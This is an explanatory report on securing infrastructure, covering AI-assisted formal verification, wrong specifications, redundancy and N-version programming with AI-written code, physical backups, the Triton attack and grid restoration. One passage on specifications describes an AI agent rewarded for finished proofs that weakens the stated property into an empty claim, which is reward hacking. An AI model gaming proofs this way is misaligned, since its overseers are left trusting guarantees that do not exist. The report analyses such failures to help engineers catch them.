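Defenders of formal verification can fairly answer many of these objections by pointing out that all software depends on assumptions, but most developers never write them down. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind its proofs, so a reviewer can concentrate on a few points instead of reading thousands of lines of code. The list includes about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and devices that can write directly to memory.

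Once an assumption is listed, someone can test it, prove it or design the system so that less depends on it. The seL4 researchers removed the compiler from their list for some processors by proving that its output was correct. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the places where verified code meets other software, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. seL4's July release fixed the cache problem, and its developers said that checking assumptions was one of the release's main aims.

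Formal verification relies on the assumption that the proof checker is correct, and AI has made that assumption a more pressing concern. A security tool may merely shift our trust from the original software to the tool. CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) presents proof assistants, programs for writing and checking proofs, as the solution to this problem. The traditional argument is that a checker can be small enough for experts to examine thoroughly. But de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents found vulnerabilities in Lean's checker.

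Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and users can run the same proof through all of them. AI wrote one of these and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. That should rule out programming mistakes in that checker, but its compiler could still introduce an error. The developers also made a version in another programming language, with a different compiler. A false proof would have to get past both versions, and the two compilers are very unlikely to share the same bug.

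People still have to judge whether the specification is right. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI to write about 6.5 million lines of proof about the messaging app Signal. The proof relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. That is 0.4% of the proof's length, so people could review it, but it would be a lot of work.

Some assumptions about the physical world always remain, and someone has to keep checking them for as long as the system is in use. The water company can compare the tank's sensor with a measuring stick once a month, but an attacker could start falsifying the readings the next day. The controller could also compare the reading with the amount of water the pump should have delivered. A reading stuck at 60% after hours of pumping would then raise an alarm, unless the attacker had also falsified the flow figures.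 The tank's separate float switch would still work, because it doesn't rely on either figure.

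## Has AI made formal verification cheap enough for infrastructure?

AI has made proofs cheap enough for some small programs that many organisations share, but verifying all the software in a power plant is still infeasible. Writing the proofs is no longer the only obstacle, because someone has to decide what to prove and owners have to install the verified software. Formal verification would also have done little against most of the known attacks on infrastructure.

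### What would a million lines cost?

The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years verifying a kernel with 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, or 460 specialists working for five years. The table shows the savings if AI cut this labor by a factor of ten or a hundred.

| Lines of code | At seL4's rate | Ten times cheaper | A hundred times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
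| 1,200 | 2.8 person-years | 3 months for one person | 10 days for one person |
| 200,000 | 460 person-years | 46 person-years | 5 person-years |
| 1 million | 2,300 person-years | 230 person-years | 23 person-years |
| 10 million | 23,000 person-years | 2,300 person-years | 230 person-years |

If a specialist costs $200,000 a year, verifying a million lines of code would cost $460 million at seL4's rate. At a hundredth of that rate, it would cost $4.6 million plus the cost of running the AI. A manufacturer that sells controllers to thousands of utilities might pay the lower amount, but probably not the higher one.

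These figures are only a rough guide, because the effort per line varies. Nine of the 20 person-years went into general tools and methods. Excluding those nine, a million lines would take about 1,300 person-years. But a larger program has more parts that affect one another, so each line may take longer to verify. The effort also depends on what the engineers want to prove. Proving that a program never crashes is much easier than proving that it always does what it should.

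Even code that does the same job can vary greatly in size and complexity. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes two versions of a routine that compares pieces of text. The simple version has 14 machine instructions and 4 jumps, which are points where the program may continue somewhere else. The version optimised for a modern server processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

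Directly measured time savings from AI are modest so far. Lean FRO (2026), which develops the proof assistant Lean, describes an AI-assisted proof about part of a programming language that took 27 working days. The work was expected to take five to six months without AI, so by that estimate AI made it four or five times faster. *LAFVT* (Jorgensen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for checking 192 functions in RIOT, an operating system for small connected devices, from 288 hours to 30. However, it did so partly by running many checks at once, and it examines a program's behaviour only up to a fixed number of steps.

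### Mathematics as a guide

The most impressive AI-written proofs are in mathematics. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by one researcher, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a similar project on the classification of finite simple groups, whose published proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's agents finished in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published proof.

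The Fermat proof has 13 million lines, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post. The original seL4 proof had 200,000 lines, so the length of a proof is no longer much of an obstacle for AI.

But mathematicians agreed long ago on what Fermat's Last Theorem states. For most industrial software, nobody has written a precise specification, and the people who use it may disagree about what it should do. For example, they may disagree about whether a controller should let an operator run the pump when the tank is nearly full if firefighters are about to need the water. Unlike a theorem, software also changes, and an update may need a new proof.

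AI's record on software proofs was poor until recently. In mid-2025, the best model tested on 189 small programming tasks proved only 3.6% of them correct with one attempt each, according to *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) shows AI models failing to prove a typical seL4 theorem, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof checker. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) presents an AI prover for seL4's proofs and reports a 54% success rate in one test.

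By July, researchers no longer needed such specialised systems. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports better results from an ordinary AI coding tool that received a whole lemma (an intermediate result in a proof) and could use any approach to prove it. The tests used different tasks, so they don't give a rate of progress, but results clearly improved a lot within a year.

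### What AI has proved about real software

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents these proofs as evidence that verification no longer takes years of expert effort. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

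The researchers avoided writing most of the specifications from scratch. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that they automatically turned these tests into specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input smaller than 64 megabytes could make the program fail. In the process, it found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

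This is a big achievement, but the guarantee is narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers 239 specific ways of calling the libraries, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most people run these libraries on other processors, as Leip notes. A proof that a controller never crashes also wouldn't stop an intruder from flooding a town if the controller obeys every command the intruder sends.

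Leip's team at the security company Zellic is trying to close the processor gap. The team started in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had verified the complete run of a program on x86, the type of processor in most servers. The proof assumes that the program runs on the exact processor model in the team's test machine and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

In a more ambitious project, Google DeepMind used its AlphaProof Code system to prove that the compiled code for one-to-one chats in the messaging app Signal keeps messages secret and authentic, under stated assumptions about the underlying cryptography. The work took four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), and the AI agents picked out about 1% of the code for people to review more closely. The proof doesn't cover group chats,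 the phone apps, key generation or leaks through timing, as *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* explains.

Four weeks is very fast, but we can't infer the cost from that, because many agents can work at once. We can't infer it from the length of the proof either. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) puts the length at over three million lines, while the research paper gives 6.5 million.

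Large technology companies already use some verified code in their products. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* announces verified versions of two standard cryptographic algorithms, with AI agents writing some of the proofs. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs automated reasoning every time it updates its S3 storage service. AWS has also used Lean to prove properties of Cedar, its language for access rules. These companies employ specialists and control their own servers, unlike a small waterworks.

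### Projects without results yet

HighVoltage, a project conceived and funded by the think tank RAND, is closer to infrastructure. The companies Galois and Math Inc. want to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program in the Linux kernel that creates encrypted connections between computers. These lines carry out the handshake, in which two computers confirm each other's identity and agree on keys. Galois' *High Voltage* mentions that industrial control systems use WireGuard.

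At seL4's rate, the work would take nearly three person-years, but the project aims to finish in days or weeks. Galois is using established tools, while Math Inc. is attempting the same proof in Lean. If they fail, they plan to document where the tools or the AI fell short. They have not announced a result.

Signal Shot is a public project to verify the Signal protocol and the code that implements it. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO announced it in April 2026 (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). The Beneficial AI Foundation planned to begin with mathematical models of the protocol and its possible attackers. DeepMind's later proof partly overlaps with this work, but Signal Shot works from the source code rather than the compiled program. Signal's engineers also already maintain some proofs. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes how a computer rechecks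 proofs about one new component whenever someone changes the code.

DARPA's PROVERS programme aims to let ordinary developers keep proofs up to date as software changes, and its TRACTOR programme aims to translate old C code automatically into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. DARPA also helped fund *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026). In 2025, according to Runtime Verification, DARPA's Rob McHenry argued that formal methods and AI together could "virtually eliminate software vulnerabilities" in critical infrastructure, but no project has come close to doing so for even one utility.

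### Did the AI prove the right thing?

*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) argues that AI's mistakes matter less in proofs than elsewhere, because the checker automatically rejects an invalid proof. But the checker can't reject a wrong specification, which AI may now have written too.

Suppose an AI agent has to prove that the tank's pump is off whenever the reading is above 80%. It might instead prove that the pump is off whenever the reading is both above 80% and below 40%. No reading is both, so the statement is true of any program, including one that never stops the pump. An agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement this way.

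AI tools already make this kind of mistake. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a tool that had to translate into Lean the deliberately wrong calculation that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool specified that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption was impossible and the false conclusion became provable.

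Formal models of existing software can be wrong too. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude to formally describe a widely used program for coordinating servers, it essentially reproduced a textbook description of the program's method, which had little to do with the code. In the researchers' benchmark, descriptions by leading AI models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real program. The company that published the article sells verification services, so it benefits if specifications need experts, but the examples come from other researchers.

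Checking that a formal proof proves the right statement can take a lot of work, even in mathematics. Xena estimates that a reader would have to examine around 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure that Axiom proved the right theorem, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked a key part of them. Xena also looked at 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code didn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a hurried buyer of "verified" software could easily assume that the proof covers the software's main requirements.

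Some checks take fairly little work. Engineers can look for a realistic situation that satisfies all the assumptions, which would expose the empty statement about the pump. They can run the mathematical model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. They can also put a known bug back into the program and see whether it violates the specification. DeepMind did this with two old Signal bugs, and both violated one of its security theorems.

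In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote verified security software and its specifications, and the researchers relied on human reviewers to compare the specifications with the published standards. A reviewer of a treatment plant's software may have no such standard, and would need to understand the plant as well as the mathematics.

### Old code and installed equipment

Much infrastructure software is old C code or firmware (the software built into a device), which manufacturers usually keep secret. Proofs about compiled programs help because they don't require the source code, but engineers still need a copy of the firmware, a mathematical description of the processor and some idea of what the manufacturer intended the firmware to do. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that older programming languages may lack both a precise mathematical definition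 and the tools for writing proofs.

If an attempt to verify software reveals a bug, owners still have to install the fix like any other patch. Replacing old software with a verified version is a bigger change. Where safety rules apply, a regulator may have to approve the new version, however good the proof is.

New equipment could come with verified software, but it would spread slowly, and cheaper proofs would not make owners replace old equipment any sooner. Suppose every new controller had verified software from 2027, and owners replaced each controller after 15 years. If the existing controllers' ages were evenly spread, a third would have been replaced by 2032 and two-thirds by 2037.

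### Starting with small, shared components

The best candidates for formal verification are small programs that many systems depend on and that owners can update. Cryptographic libraries, software for encrypted connections, such as WireGuard, and the code that reads incoming files or messages fit this description. One proof can protect thousands of sites. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* calls verifying widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines a lower-risk investment, although it would still take considerable resources. It also recommends making concrete plans to get the verified versions into use.

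Utilities could put such components in the gateways between their office networks and their control systems, because gateways are easier to replace than controllers. At a waterworks, a verified gateway could let the office read the tank's level while blocking every command to the pump. The specification would be short, and the operators could probably understand it.

Even a small verified program depends on the software that runs it. De Moura describes how an AI model without special training in proofs converted the compression program zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that later fuzz tests of a verified version of zlib found a memory error in the Lean software that runs the program, which the proof hadn't covered.

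Writing specifications can help find bugs even before anyone finishes a proof. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that ordinary AI review missed several bugs in blockchain software that became apparent once engineers had specified precisely what the software should do.

### Would verified code have stopped past attacks?

The table compares what attackers relied on with what verified code could have changed. It includes NotPetya because that malware spread partly through a flaw in software that many organisations used.

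| Attack | What the attackers relied on | Effect of verified code |
|---|---|---|
| Maroochy Shire, 2000 | Equipment that obeyed any correctly formed radio command | None without an added check on the sender |
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | Four zero-days in Windows, and controllers that accepted altered programs | Could have removed the zero-days |
| Ukraine, 2015 | E-mail attachments and control of operators' workstations | Very little |
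| Kyiv, 2016 | Valid commands to circuit breakers, and a known flaw in protective relays | Could have blocked the attack on the relays, which apparently failed anyway |
| NotPetya, 2017 | An infected software update, a Windows flaw and stolen passwords | Could have closed one of several routes |
| Poland, 2025 | Default passwords, exposed remote access and a misconfigured mobile network | Very little |
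| Switzerland, 2026 | Weak passwords and known vulnerabilities | Could have stopped break-ins that used a software flaw |

Stuxnet is the strongest example in favor of verification, because the attackers needed zero-days in Windows to reach an isolated plant. But Windows has tens of millions of lines of code, so verifying all of it would take thousands of person-years even if AI cut the work by a factor of ten. Verifying only the parts that Stuxnet exploited would have been much easier, but defenders would have had to know in advance which parts to choose.

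In most of the other attacks, the software largely worked as designed, accepting a correct password or obeying a valid command. Runtime Verification found the same pattern in four breaches at technology companies in spring 2026 and argues that writing a specification would have exposed the misplaced trust. That seems right, but a water company doesn't need formal proofs to list who is allowed to control its pumps.

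Verification will probably be more useful in the future than it would have been against past attacks. Attackers used default passwords because they worked. If owners change those passwords and take their controllers off the internet, attackers will have more reason to look for flaws in the software, and AI has made such flaws much easier to find. A verified gateway would then be considerably more useful than it would have been in Poland, where attackers could have used a default password to get through it.

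## How much does redundancy help against a deliberate attacker?

If an attacker gets past the gateway, a backup can still limit the damage, but only if it doesn't share the weakness that let the attacker defeat the main system. Copies of the same software nearly always share it. The most dependable backups are physically different from the equipment they protect.

### The mathematics of backups

Engineers call each separate means of performing a function a channel. If each of *n* channels fails with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, the probability that all of them fail is:

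*p*ⁿ

With three channels and *p* = 0.01, this is 0.01³, or one in a million.

In practice, some failures have a common cause, such as a flood or a faulty software update. Suppose that a share β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable every channel together, while the rest are independent. Then:

Probability that all channels fail ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

If β is 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is less than 0.000001. The total is about one in a thousand, so an engineer who ignored common causes would think the system a thousand times safer than it is.

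| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that all three channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

Extra channels soon stop helping. With β at 0.1, a second channel reduces the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 925. A third reduces it only to about 1 in 1,000, and even a hundred channels would not reduce it noticeably further.

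These formulas describe accidental failures. An attacker with an exploit for one controller can use it on an identical controller a minute later, which pushes β towards 1 and makes three copies little better than one. If the three designs differ, the attacker needs an exploit for each, although two are enough in the many systems that follow the majority of three computers.

The next table assumes that success against one design makes success against another neither more nor less likely.

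| Attacker's chance against each design | Three identical copies | Majority of three different designs | All three different designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 51.2% |

Voting between different designs is a good defence against a weak attacker, but it is worse than using a single design if the attacker can break each design more than half the time. Voting therefore becomes less valuable as AI improves attackers' chances against every design.

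How much redundancy helps also depends on what the attacker wants. If any one of three safety devices can stop a plant, an attacker who only wants to stop it has three targets. If an attack on each device independently has a 10% chance of working, the attacker has a 27% chance of stopping the plant.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to one another, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 airliner used two separately written programs to control parts of its wings. Reliability calculations for such systems often assumed that the versions would fail independently.

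Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar readings to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases.

The 27 programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right in more than 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed in 1,255 cases, while independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

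About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, but a computer's rounding can make the results differ. The shared faults involved programmers from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working separately tend to make mistakes on the same parts.

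Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also thought that 200 acceptance tests were too few and the program was too small.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that the experiment's programs failed less often than the programs in those of the critics' own experiments that had published failure rates. The critics had counted identical faults but hadn't tested whether their programs failed together, which can happen even when the faults are quite different, because different faults can cause failures on the same input.

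The reply is one side of a bitter argument, but it cites a replication that is hard to dismiss. A NASA-led team, which included one of the critics, studied 20 programs developed with a method close to the one the critics recommended and also found that failures were not independent. The critics were right that one small program can't show how often large industrial systems fail together, as Knight and Leveson had themselves said.

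Voting still reduced failures in the experiment. On average, a single program failed in about 700 of the million cases, and a group of three failed in about 40. The published failure counts imply that a group of three would have failed in roughly one case if the programs had failed independently.

### Would AI-written programs fail together?

AI removes a major practical objection to N-version programming, the cost of writing everything several times. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents based on 23 models implement the 1986 specification in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests.

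| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one program, per million cases | About 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs voting | About 40 | 131 |
| Cases in which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

The AI-written programs were individually better than the student programs, but voting reduced their failures only threefold, compared with about seventeenfold for the student programs. Groups of three AI-written programs therefore failed more often than groups of three student programs.

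One geometrical mistake was especially common, and it appeared in programs written by different companies' agents in different languages. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many AI-written programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle containing them. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three only 419 times, so voting mostly removed the unusual mistakes and left the common ones.

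The last two rows of the table are weak evidence that AI-written programs share fewer errors than the students' programs did. The 429 shared failures are only about four times the expected number, but the program with 10,469 failures accounts for much of that expected number. Among the 13 programs in Pascal, the language the students used, Ron and colleagues expected about three shared failures and found 419.

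The comparison with people is still uncertain. Shape of Code notes that later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 one. Both studies also used the same single specification.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved 24% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language or the instructions made much less difference than changing the model.

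It is unclear whether better models will share fewer errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, but many of the models they tested were small or old. By contrast, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on standard test questions, more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Results from forecasting may not carry over to programming, but this is another reason not to treat three AI models as three independent experts.

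Shared errors are more serious when someone is looking for them. A mistake that affects 419 inputs in a million might cause no trouble for years if the inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker who finds it can send one of those inputs on purpose. Separately written programs still offer some protection against exploits that depend on how a particular program uses memory.

AI can itself also become a common cause of failure, because two utilities that buy different controllers may use the same AI model to help run them. Thapa and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises an AI supplier could expose otherwise independent organisations at the same time.

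### Backups that software can't override

In the water tank, the best backups have the least in common with the PLC that runs the pump.

| Backup for the tank | What an attacker who controls the PLC still needs |
|---|---|
| A second PLC of the same model | Almost nothing new |
| A PLC from another manufacturer | A second exploit, or a password that works on both |
| A float switch that cuts power to the pump | Someone at the site |
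| An overflow pipe | Someone at the site |
| An operator who checks the level and can close a valve by hand | A way to mislead or delay the operator |

An AI model that can break into any computer still can't remotely block an overflow pipe that keeps a tank from overfilling. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* makes the more general point that mechanical safety devices limit the damage a hacked controller can do in an industrial plant. But each device prevents only one kind of harm, so the overflow pipe doesn't help if the attacker empties the tank.

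A separate digital safety system is more flexible because it can monitor many measurements and shut down a whole process. It should also have its own power supply and network, because verified software can isolate two programs on one computer but can't keep that computer running if the power fails.

Shutting down is a good response only where stopping is safe. When two separately written programs for Swedish railway signals gave different results, the signals turned red and the trains stopped. Stopping a hospital or a power grid does the harm the attacker wants, so these systems need a backup that keeps them running.

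### Triton

The 2017 Triton attack showed that a digital safety system can itself be a target. The victim was Petro Rabigh, a huge refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. E&E News reconstructed the attack from interviews and unpublished documents.

In June 2017 a safety controller shut down part of the plant for no obvious reason. Its manufacturer, Schneider Electric, examined the controller in its laboratory and found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the plant again, although the control room engineers saw nothing wrong on their screens. This time investigators found malware in at least six safety controllers.

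The malware was meant to let the attackers change what the safety controllers did. The attackers had also broken into the ordinary control system, so they might eventually have pushed the process into a dangerous state while the safety system did nothing. An investigator said the worst case was an explosion or a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

The plant's safety controllers had redundant processing units that checked one another's code. According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, a check between these units failed, and the controllers stopped the process as designed. The security company FireEye judged with moderate confidence that the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident. The complex was affected for more than a week, but nobody is known to have been hurt.

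Redundancy inside the controllers helped, but it would not have been enough against better malware. All the units ran the same code, so malware without the error might have passed the check. Experts at Schneider Electric, which made the controller, emphasised that it had worked as designed. This is true, but the company also had an interest in saying so.

The experts had a better point about the plant's precautions. The controllers had a physical key that could block reprogramming. Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* reports that staff had left the key in the programming position and the cabinets unlocked. The attackers could overwrite only controllers whose key was in that position, so turning it to another position would probably have protected the safety system, even from a very sophisticated attacker.

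In 2022 US prosecutors unsealed charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of Russia's defence ministry. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that he and others also tried, unsuccessfully, to hack a US company that ran similar refineries. No court has tested these claims. CERT-EU (2019) reports that the Triton attackers were inside the network at another site for almost a year before they reached the computer that programs the safety system.

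So this attack, too, took patience and apparently had state support. AI may now let a smaller group write such malware faster, although PLCBench didn't test AI agents against separate safety systems.

### Starting from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory, has developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. Security teams usually begin with a list of vulnerabilities and try to fix the most serious. INL's method begins with the events that the organisation could not survive, and has four steps:

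1. **Choose the worst outcomes.** Managers and engineers pick the few events that would cause unacceptable harm.
2. **Trace what they depend on.** The team maps the equipment, software, suppliers and people involved in each event.
3. **Plan the attack.** The team works out how an attacker would cause the event and what information and access the attacker would need.
4. **Remove the path.** Engineers change the system so that the attack can't produce the event, or so that staff would notice in time.

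Suppose a waterworks decides its worst outcome is a poisonous dose of a treatment chemical. A security team might install better monitoring on the computer that controls the dosing pump, while an engineer might fit a smaller pump that can't deliver a dangerous dose even at full speed. With the smaller pump, an attacker could still take over the computer but would have much less reason to.

The smaller pump protects against attackers of any skill, including future AI agents, without anyone having to find the software's flaws first. This is a big advantage over auditing when AI models improve every few months. The protection can also last as long as the pump, whereas software needs regular patches.

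The method has drawbacks, however. A smaller pump may be too weak when the river is unusually dirty, and removing a remote connection means someone has to drive to the site. A careful study takes engineers weeks or months, which a small utility may not be able to spare. The team can protect only against outcomes it has thought of. Each waterworks might reasonably decide that a two-hour outage is tolerable, although the same outage at 500 waterworks at once would be a national emergency.

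### When backups make things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding safeguards can reduce safety. His paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) is about guards at US nuclear facilities. Many people wanted more guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Sagan described three ways this could backfire.

Extra guards might cause a new common failure, because any of them could be a traitor. If each guard has a one in a thousand chance of helping terrorists, a force of ten has a 1% chance of including such a person, and a force of 100 has about a 10% chance. Guards may also become less careful because they expect their colleagues to notice any problem, and managers who feel safer may take greater risks.

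The same problems affect machines. In 1966 a metal plate added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety feature came loose, blocked coolant flow and caused part of the fuel to melt. A digital safety system is another computer that someone can hack, and operators may learn to ignore it after false alarms.

Under the formula for common causes, an extra backup can easily make a system less safe. With *p* at 0.01 and β at 0.1, a third channel lowers the risk by only 0.00008. If its added complexity raises β to 0.11, the risk is slightly higher than with two channels.

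In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn agreed that these problems were real and thought some US nuclear plants had experienced similar ones. But he replied that Sagan's argument shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would be useless, and noted that Sagan accepted this. For example, the two-person rule for nuclear weapons adds a second person who could be careless or disloyal, but it also prevents one traitor from acting alone.

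Sagan's objection is strongest against backups that are complicated and resemble the main system. An overflow pipe adds hardly any complexity and gives an attacker nothing to hack. It can still be neglected, because nobody notices a blockage until the tank overflows. Testing backups regularly, sometimes without warning staff, remedies this.

### Restoring power

Backups also include the means to restore service. How long that takes largely determines whether an attack becomes a catastrophe, since an hour without power is an inconvenience.

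Large power transformers are among the hardest parts of a grid to replace. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, many are built to order, and delivery can take two years or more. American utilities therefore share some spares. In 2012 the US government and its partners tested a transformer designed for emergencies. Crews moved it from St Louis to Houston and put it into service in less than a week. A hacker can't damage a spare stored in a warehouse, but spares can replace all the damaged transformers only if there are enough of them with the right voltages.

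Even undamaged equipment can be hard to restart. Most large power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls before they can generate any. After a complete blackout, operators begin with a few "black-start" generators, often hydroelectric or diesel, that can start without the grid. They use these to start larger power stations, then reconnect customers in small groups so that supply and demand stay balanced. Finally, they connect the restored areas to each other.

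Operators can restore power quickly after a large blackout. Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power on 28 April 2025, in a blackout that was not a cyberattack, and operators restored the grid within about 16 hours. They had help from connections to neighbouring countries, which an isolated grid would lack.

Black-start generators can also fail together. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, more than half of the state's 28 black-start generators had problems. The grid narrowly avoided a complete collapse, so Texas didn't need them.

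An attacker who is still inside the network could undo the operators' work. In 2018, DARPA had utility crews practice restarting a small, isolated grid on Plum Island, New York, while a team of hackers kept attacking it. Crews need trustworthy offline copies of their software and settings, and a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the public network.

### Working by hand

Manual operation is the most flexible backup, and Ukrainian crews used it to end the blackouts of 2015 and 2016. It requires equipment that people can still operate by hand, enough staff to reach every site, and workers who have practised. A utility that automates its pumping stations and then cuts its staff may lose this backup unintentionally.

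In a survey by the training provider SANS Institute, only 15% of respondents thought their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The IT Nerd (2026) notes in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* that an industry coalition cited the survey in a November 2026 report. Some of the other organisations could presumably continue at a reduced level. The answers are also estimates, and people who haven't tried to run a plant by hand for two days may be too optimistic.

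Even so, 48 hours is short compared with the week-long blackout in GovAI's scenario or the months Ukraine's control centres needed to recover fully. A utility can't learn from a one-afternoon drill whether it has enough people for a second week of night shifts.

John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that the coalition's advice was excellent but 15 or 20 years late, and that such advice often overlooks how hard it is to replace old equipment. Manual drills are one of the few improvements that don't require replacing that equipment.

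### Who would lead the response?

If attackers hit several sectors at once, someone would also have to decide who gets scarce spare parts, fuel and repair crews. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* explains that CISA would coordinate the American response but has no clear power to direct other agencies. The agencies would meet in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which is meant to be an informal forum. Private companies own most of the infrastructure and, with some exceptions, don't have to cooperate with the government.

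CSIS recommends giving a lead organisation, such as CISA, more authority. It also recommends a physical operations centre where officials from different agencies can work together, because the attack might disrupt their digital communications. Both proposals seem sensible, but a single centre could become a bottleneck or a target. Local crews should be able to start restoring power without waiting for the centre's instructions, as long as they coordinate before reconnecting their part of the grid to the rest.

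## Do security reforms come only after a major incident?

Many infrastructure owners won't replace old controllers, fit physical backups or practise running a plant by hand unless somebody pays for it or requires it. Incidents often speed up security reform, but many change very little, and some important reforms came before any disaster. Past cases therefore only partly support the common view that institutions ignore warnings until a disaster happens and then reform quickly.

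### Focusing events

The political scientist Thomas Birkland set out the theory behind this view in his 1997 book *After Disaster*. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals a danger of greater harm, and that affects a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public also learn of it at about the same time, so officials and companies can't easily keep the problem off the agenda.

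Oil spills are a good example. Congress had argued for about 15 years over who should pay for them when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later.

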